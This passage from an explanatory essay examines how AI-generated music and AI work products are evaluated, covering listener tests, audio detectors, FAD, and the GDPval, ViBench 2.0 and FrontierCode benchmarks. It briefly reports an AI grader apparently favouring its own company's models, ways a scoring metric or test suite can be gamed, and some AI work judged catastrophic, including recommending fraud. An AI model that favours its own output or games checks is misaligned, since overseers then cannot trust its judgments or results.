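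However, the two sets also contained different songs, and some AI songs are easier to spot than others. When the researchers let difficulty vary by pair in their main statistical model, the advantage of similar pairs was no longer significant at the 5% level. A fairer test would use the same AI songs in both sets and change only the human songs.

Participants who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music services. Many listeners cited the vocals or lyrics as reasons for their choices. Those who mentioned the vocals, the sound or technical aspects of the recording were right more often. One heard "the air in the microphone" on the p's and b's of a singer they took to be human, and another noticed a noise at the end of each word that they had also heard in AI-made videos.

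Listeners recognize songs from some AI generators far more often than songs from others. In *SONICS* (2024), three people listened to 25-second clips and identified 82% of the songs from one version of Suno as AI-generated, but only 23% of those from one version of Udio, a rival service. An average detection rate for "AI music" therefore depends on which generators the researchers include.

*Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) reports a test similar to the Oregon contest, using a program that imitates Beethoven. Among 20 listeners with at least 11 years of musical education, nine picked the real Beethoven as the human piece, nine chose the program's, and two were unsure. The paper concludes that even experts cannot distinguish the program's music from Beethoven's. But a 9–9 split is compatible with experts being right anywhere from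 26% to 74% of the time. The listeners also compared only one sample of each, so even a test with 2,000 experts could have shown only that this particular sample was hard to identify.

### Fréchet audio distance

Listening takes time, so developers usually score music generators automatically. The most common score, the Fréchet audio distance (FAD), uses the same formula as the Fréchet distance for images, but takes its features from VGGish, a network that classifies sounds rather than photographs.

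*Fréchet Audio Distance* (2018) introduced a measure, FAD, for evaluating programs that clean up poor recordings. Older measures compared a cleaned recording with the original, undamaged one, so they would have given a lower score to a version that differed from the original, even if people thought it sounded more like a studio recording. FAD avoids this by comparing a whole set of cleaned recordings with a large collection of studio music.

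If the comparison leaves out the original, a program can score well without restoring the song. For example, a program that replaced every noisy song with some other studio recording could get an excellent Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD).

Researchers disagree about how well FAD matches listeners' judgments. Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, warned that few people had checked this. They found that a small sample of music, the wrong features or a poor reference collection could distort the score. With better choices, the score agreed well with ratings of sound and musical quality. *Accompaniment Prompt Adherence* (2025) cites evidence that FAD works better for music with features from CLAP, a network that matches sounds with written descriptions.

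*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) still reports only a weak correlation between FAD and people's preferences, three years after Gui and colleagues' work. These findings may not conflict, because Gui and colleagues selected the features and reference collections that agreed best with listeners, and a developer who uses the default settings doesn't get that benefit. People can also prefer a song that isn't better recorded or more skilfully written.

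More seriously, FAD rewards music for being typical of the reference collection. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite the argument that musicians sometimes want a tool to depart from its training data, which such a score may discourage. They also note that a song's words, singing and accompaniment must work together from one section to the next. If the features describe only short stretches of sound, a generator could score well with music like EMI's, which convinced Hofstadter for three seconds but not for thirty. Researchers now also use live contests in which people vote for the better of two songs, and models trained to predict such votes, but they have not settled on a standard method.

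### What detectors hear

Detectors can usually distinguish AI music from human music, even when listeners miss the difference. According to *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, current detectors are more than 99% accurate at sorting complete tracks into human and fully AI-generated ones.

In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) looked for traces that reveal music as AI-generated. They collected 361,166 tracks, including human music and the output of ten generators. Some of the traces are musical, such as chord sequences that don't fit the style or passages that a performer couldn't physically play, and an attentive musician might notice them. Others are by-products of how the software makes sound. Many generators first produce a compact version of the music and then expand it into full audio, which can leave regularly spaced peaks among the sound's frequencies. Deezer's detector checks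 for such peaks.

A detector can identify AI-generated music without judging the music itself. In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026), researchers trained one on ordinary human recordings and, as the "AI" examples, the same recordings passed through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds sound. The tunes and performances were identical in both groups, so the detector could learn only the traces that EnCodec leaves. It would presumably also flag a human performance compressed this way.

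That detector couldn't distinguish a fully generated track from one that combined a real singer with an AI accompaniment, or an AI singer with a real accompaniment. This matters because many musicians use AI for only part of a song. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* proposes estimating the share of the sound that comes from AI instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

Detectors are also less reliable outside the laboratory. López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues (2026) tested them on 40 hours of real television in *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring*. The detectors' accuracy fell, and human and AI music often received similar scores, even when the detector had been trained on simulated broadcasts. Liu and colleagues built their benchmark to test detectors on other difficulties, including compressed files, pitch changes, deliberate attempts to fool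 them and unfamiliar generators.

Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music. Yet Deezer found at least one such track in the playlists of nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026. These are different groups, so the figures don't show how many listeners were mistaken. The 57% figure is also very sensitive to false alarms, because even rare errors add up when a detector checks many songs. If a detector wrongly flagged one human song in 1,000, it would find "AI music" in about 63% of playlists with 1,000 human songs. The 57% is informative only if Deezer's detector wrongly flags human songs far less often than that.

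### Copying songs

A generator could also pass a blind test by reproducing a human song from its training data. Figueiredo and colleagues excluded participants who recognised any of the songs, which made sense for their study but would make such copying harder to detect. If Suno had reproduced an obscure human recording, listeners would have had good reason to call it human. An artist's fans would be better at spotting copies of that artist's songs.

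There is some evidence that music generators produce close matches to existing songs. *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026) includes 30 cases of possible plagiarism by AI, taken from articles by Ed Newton-Rex and by GEMA, the German music-rights organisation. These cases were chosen for their resemblance to existing songs, so they show that close matches occur but can't be used to estimate how often.

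Copying is also harder to define for music than for photographs. A generated song can repeat a melody with new words, a different singer and another tempo, so a comparison of the two recordings might find little in common. The study therefore treats resemblance as a matter of degree. It gives people and software a reference track and two others, and examines whether they agree on which of the two is closer to the reference.

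The legal disputes are partly about whether developers may train on songs without permission. A developer could infringe by training on a song even if its model never reproduces it. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that record labels' lawsuits over training data were continuing in October 2026, although some companies had reached settlements and licensing deals. The Munich Regional Court had also issued one judgment in 2025 and another in 2026. The deals don't settle other people's claims or show that the musicians themselves agreed or were paid fairly.

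### What listeners want from music

Most people listen to music for reasons other than working out who made it, such as dancing, concentrating or getting over a breakup. A blind test of a song's origin doesn't measure how well the song serves those purposes.

*Echoes of Humanity*, by Figueiredo and colleagues, describes an earlier study by Grötschla and colleagues, who used descriptions of independent artists' songs to generate similar ones. Listeners generally preferred the AI songs, but they might not prefer them to hits, since most of the human artists were not well known. *Echoes of Humanity* also cites a preprint by White and colleagues, which reports that people find AI music less expressive than comparable human music. The two results are compatible, because people could like a song while finding it less expressive.

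A single AI song may not have to be very good to match a human-made one. A Scientific American writer who tried an AI song felt no thrill and no urge to replay it, but added that the same was true of most songs.

Knowing that a computer wrote the music may change how people respond. Cope liked to play EMI's pieces to people without telling them the source. He told Johnson that listeners were obviously moved and speculated about what the composer had meant, but wouldn't admit to being moved once he explained that a computer had written the music. This is a single composer's account of informal demonstrations, and people may have been embarrassed at being fooled. To measure the effect of an AI label, researchers would play the same track to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one that it was AI.

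Surveys measure attitudes to AI music rather than reactions to a song. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 40% of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music without listening to it, while 66% said they would try it at least once out of curiosity, so some people evidently said both. In Alexander's art test, people who disliked AI art often chose an AI picture as their favourite, so the 40% who said they would skip AI music might enjoy it if nobody told them what it was.

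That wouldn't necessarily make their objection irrational. Someone who wants background music for a run loses nothing if a machine wrote it, but someone who plays a song about grief because they believe the singer lived through it loses something on learning that there is no singer. Who made the song is part of why that listener plays it, and a blind test withholds that information.

Streaming data is better evidence than listeners' stated opinions, though it also needs careful interpretation. In late 2025, fully AI-generated tracks made up 34% of the music uploaded to Deezer each day but only about 0.5% of streams. Up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, so real listeners' plays of AI tracks may have made up as little as 0.15% of all streams. The share is low partly because Deezer keeps such tracks out of its recommendations, so fewer people come across them. Belfiore (2026) reports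 in *Deezer* that by July 2026, AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads but still accounted for few streams.

Some AI acts have drawn large audiences, such as Sienna Rose, which collected millions of Spotify streams in late 2025. *Dream machine* argues that such acts reach the charts and make money but don't become stars, because the public loses interest as soon as the news stories stop. But the examples are recent, and most human musicians don't become stars either. Still, if fans want to follow a particular person's life and career, a perfect imitation of that person's next song wouldn't give them that.

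## Grading whether the work does its job

Someone who plays music while running doesn't need to know who wrote it, and a company that orders a sales forecast or a booking website mainly wants something it can use. Three recent tests try to measure whether AI can supply that. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare an AI system's work with another professional's. ViBench 2.0, from the app-building service Replit, checks whether finished web products work. Cognition's FrontierCode tests whether programmers would accept an AI's change to their project. All three companies sell AI products, so each has a stake in the results.

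### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations done mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files to work from, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, which take a professional nearly seven hours on average.

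A grader from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, so the model's work wins, ties or loses against the human's. OpenAI collected three attempts at each public task from each model and had three people grade each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model.

The professional's work sets the standard, but the model doesn't have to imitate it, so a report organised in a completely different way can still win. Graders don't have to guess which work came from AI. OpenAI hides the source only to keep prejudice out of the ranking. The work can still reveal its source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

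Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time. To calculate this, Patwardhan and colleagues scored a verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, then subtracted the difference between the two graders' scores from 1. A win and a tie count as half an agreement. Graders who tossed a coin to pick winners would agree 50% of the time, so one expert's verdict on one task is weak evidence. Averaging over 1,980 verdicts removes much of this noise but not a bias that most of the graders share.

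Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original results, with 47.6% wins or ties. Counting ties with wins makes the model look slightly closer to the professionals than it was. If 10% of comparisons are ties, two equally good workers will each win 45%, so each will score 55% on wins or ties.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported GDPval scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These scores count both wins and ties, so GPT-5.5 must have won more often than it lost unless at least about 70% of its comparisons were ties. OpenAI didn't report a GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

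The analysis firm Artificial Analysis publishes newer scores, using the 220 public tasks but comparing models with one another. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges picks the winners, and the firm turns the results into Elo ratings, as in chess, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the firm's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1866. These ratings rank the models but can't show whether any of them beats a professional, because the comparison includes no professional's work.

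Even in the original version, work that loses to the human's can still be useful. OpenAI had other experts review a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of its work bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of cases they thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. Most of the rest was "acceptable but subpar". If a client just needs something usable, treating every loss as a failure would wrongly reject a lot of work. A win can mislead too, since it shows only that the model beat one person's attempt.

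### ViBench 2.0

Early tests of AI web design measured how closely a page resembled a reference design. *WebCraftBench* (2026) points out that this method is repeatable and takes few resources, but nobody uses the application during the test, so a model can get credit for features that users can't reach.

*Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) describes an example from the first version of ViBench with two builds of a password-protected notes app. After a full reload, one build hides the notes and asks for the password again. The other stays unlocked, so anyone who sits down at the computer can read them. A screenshot taken before the reload probably wouldn't show the problem.

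In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), an agent builds 17 web products modelled on widely used software, each through a series of about 14 feature requests. A second agent then opens each finished product in a web browser and works through test plans, 544 in all. Georgian's *Vibe Check*, an account of how the first ViBench came about, gives one example of a test plan, clicking through a booking as a customer would. The well-known products supply ideas for what to build, and a build can look nothing like the original and still pass.

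A build counts as working only if it passes every plan. The three strongest of the nine models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Catasta calls this a reliability gap, but as with ProgramBench, much of the gap comes from requiring a perfect score. If results were independent, a build with a 98% chance of passing each plan would pass all 32 plans for an average product only 52% of the time.

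The strict score is still more useful for someone about to launch the product, because a shop where everything works except the checkout can't sell anything. Scores are rising quickly. Across three releases of one family of models, the share of fully working builds on the public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. No model with downloadable weights produced a fully working product.

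Models have probably trained on open-source imitations of popular products, so a model could still pass by copying one from memory. A customer who wants a standard booking site may not mind, but the score would then be weaker evidence that the model could build something unusual. Catasta keeps nine of the 17 products private, but a model may still draw on similar software from its training data, as with MirrorCode's private programs.

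### FrontierCode

METR found in its maintainer study that many patches pass the automated tests but wouldn't be merged, and FrontierCode addresses this problem. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Each maintainer spent over 40 hours per task and wrote a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging the result.

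Some criteria are "blockers", meaning the maintainer would refuse a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, including less serious ones such as readability. Ordinary tests check what the code does, and an AI model judges qualities like style.

Two of the methods deal with weaknesses in older tests. If a patch uses a different function name from the one a test expects, an AI model can adapt the test to fit. This should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified. However, the model may also change the patched program, so it might repair a real fault. FrontierCode also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code. They have to fail there, because a test that passes while the bug is present isn't detecting it.

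The task writers also tested their own rubrics. To look for false acceptances, each tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete patch. To look for false rejections, each wrote a correct patch unlike the reference solution and checked that it passed. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as a reduction in false acceptances compared with SWE-bench Pro and in another as a reduction in both kinds of error compared with leading benchmarks generally.

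When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. On the harder version released in October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

The new version doesn't treat the human programmer's change as the standard. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. Reviewers often found cases the accepted code handled wrongly. In one task, an AI agent found a security hole in that code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Requiring the original behaviour there would have rewarded models for reproducing the hole.

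### The companies behind the tests

OpenAI's first GDPval results put a competitor's model ahead of its own, so simple favouritism doesn't explain them. But a company can also influence a test by choosing what to include. GDPval excludes physical work, tasks that require talking to other people and tasks that depend on proprietary software, leaving the kind of work that a chatbot company can most easily offer to do.

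Replit has a practical reason to want accurate results. It uses ViBench 2.0 to choose the models for its service, and *Partial Routing* (2026) reports that it uses ViBench alongside trials with live users to check changes to its agent. But Replit also benefits if the public believes that people can build whole products without writing code. Georgian, which helped create the first ViBench, invests in Replit.

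Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, keeps FrontierCode's tasks private so that developers can't train on them. This also means that outsiders can't easily check whether the rubrics are fair. Artificial Analysis includes its own implementation of FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 tasks, in its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*. That gives a second set of scores, but Cognition's criteria still determine what counts as good code.

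### Writing down the job

All of these tests still require someone to say what the work is for, and the difficulty of doing that is what leads evaluators to use references. GDPval's requests are unusually complete, with experts rating 89% of the public tasks as well specified in its reviews.

Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find figures in the attached files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. A good GDPval score may therefore overstate how well a model would handle a vague request from a manager, such as "sort out the budget".

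FrontierCode's task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, and the agent has to work out what the maintainer wants from the existing code and a few general guidelines. This is closer to how programmers work, but it again allows the rubric to include unstated requirements.

In one task, the agent has to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings to a program's error output, and use it for every warning in the program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees exactly the same text either way, but under the rubric, sending only part of a message through the function is a blocker, so Opus's patch scores zero.

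The maintainer has a reason for the rule. If someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to send warnings to a file, the first line would go there and the others would still appear on the screen. A careful programmer could work this out, whereas nobody could have deduced the name `get_annotation` from a request for better diagrams. So the requirement seems fair, but a score of zero is harsh for code that works today. Another maintainer might have asked for a small correction or made the rule worth only a few points.

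FrontierCode 2.0 has 43% more blockers than its predecessor and puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. This requirement is hidden, but it concerns what the program does, and a user would probably want it met.

All eight models that Cognition lists scored lower on the new version than on FrontierCode 1.1. Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code, so the drop doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from requirements that the agent has to guess.

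### How the work looks

A grader choosing the better of two reports can be swayed by things that have little to do with their content. An OpenAI experiment on GDPval gives some idea of how much presentation matters. Originally, more than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers then instructed GPT-5 to turn every page into an image and inspect it before submitting, to avoid unusual characters, and to keep its covering message to four sentences.

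The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%. The rate at which experts preferred GPT-5's work to the human's rose by 5 percentage points.

Some of that gain was deserved, because nobody can send a client a report full of black squares. The instructions also told GPT-5 to compare its work with the request, which may have improved the content. But the model and its knowledge of law or accounting hadn't changed, much as GPT-4.5 was the same model with and without its persona. On a leaderboard where the top models are a few points apart, tidier slides could change the ranking.

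The first GDPval results support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and did particularly well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. A client who cares mostly about correct figures might have been better off with GPT-5.

Graders may also reward length or visible effort. In Zhao and colleagues' study of written answers, people relied on length to judge which answer came from AI, even after it had stopped being a useful clue. OpenAI told GPT-5 to be brief, so it apparently didn't expect its experts to prefer longer work.

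The evidence from AI judges is harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier version of its GDPval test. On the standard Elo scale, that means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. It may have stopped before the work was good enough, or the judging may have favoured more elaborate files. Separating these explanations would require checking whether Astra's work left out anything the client needed.

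Mistakes stated confidently are probably harder to catch than ugly slides. GDPval's graders spent an average of 109 minutes on a task the first time they graded it, about a quarter of the time it takes to do the work. That is enough time to read a financial model carefully but often not enough to rebuild it. If two spreadsheets give different totals and neither total is marked as uncertain, a grader who doesn't redo the sums may choose the neater spreadsheet. An evaluator could measure this by planting errors in well-presented work and counting how many the graders find.

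### When an AI model does the grading

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to make the same comparisons as the GDPval experts. It agreed with an expert 66% of the time, 5 percentage points below the rate at which experts agreed with one another. Since chance agreement would be about 50%, the AI grader achieved roughly three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. OpenAI still recommends using human experts, and says the AI grader can't reliably assess 12 of the 220 public tasks, in some cases because they require internet access, which it doesn't have.

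The AI grader also agreed less with the experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own output. Part of the gap could be that good work is harder to judge, since the experts also disagreed more with each other about the stronger models. But the AI grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement with each other when it judged work by other companies' models, which suggests some favouritism.

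Browser agents have a different problem. They have to operate the product before they can judge it. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) presents a test similar to ViBench, with 100 descriptions of web applications and a browser agent that tries out 964 workflows, such as signing up for an account. These workflows contain 10,131 steps.

The choice of grader made a large difference. *Vibe Code Bench* reports that pairs of graders agreed on between 31.8% and 93.6% of the steps. If each step either passes or fails, two graders tossing coins would agree on about half of them, so a pair that agrees on less than a third must differ systematically. For instance, one grader might be unable to log in and fail every step that requires it, while the other logs in and finds that those steps all work.

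Such errors matter even more when a product has to pass every test. If a browser agent wrongly fails 1% of the plans that a product should pass, a perfect product tested on 32 plans would fail at least one about 28% of the time. That agent would be too unreliable for ViBench 2.0's strict score unless something else caught its mistakes. Catasta says that Replit validated its grading procedure to keep the strict score reliable.

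### What it costs to check

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's review costs $86, based on the 109 minutes it takes and typical wages. If all 1,980 comparisons took that long, grading one model would cost about $170,000. The true figure is probably lower because graders are likely to work faster once they know a task, although OpenAI notes that experts with this much experience may cost more than typical wages.

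Tests based on a reference program are far easier to repeat, because running them again takes only computer time. Vetto describes ProgramBench's grading as deterministic, meaning that the same program should get the same result each time.

Browser agents fall in between, though most available figures combine building with grading or cover only part of the process. In one evaluation of 24 applications from the first ViBench, *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* reports $10.47 of model use per application and an average of 34 minutes for building and grading together. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) lists $22.13 per application for the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2. An average ProgramBench task cost $3.81 with Claude Opus 4.7, but that figure is for a different kind of program and excludes running the tests.

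Most of the human work on FrontierCode comes at the start. Maintainers spent at least 40 hours per task, so the 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours. Once the rubric exists, software and AI models can apply it to any number of patches, so the human time per patch falls each time someone tests another model.

People who use AI at work also have to spend time checking its output. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time a professional would save by having a model attempt a task first, reviewing the result and redoing the whole task if it wasn't good enough. They assumed the model's work would be good enough as often as it beat the human's work in GDPval.

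GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to attempt the task, and reviewing its work takes 109 minutes. The professional then has a 61% chance of having to do the task themselves, which takes 404 minutes and so adds 246 minutes on average. The total is about 360 minutes, so the professional works 1.12 times as fast as without AI.

| Model | Beat the professional | Speed-up without checking | Speed-up with checking and redoing |
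|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-4o would have made the professional slower, even though it produced its work more than 300 times as fast. Newer models win much more often, so they should save more time. The estimate may be too pessimistic about GPT-5, since the second group of experts considered much of its losing work usable. A professional could often correct such a draft instead of starting again. But the estimate leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses. The experts called about 3% of GPT-5's losing work catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud.
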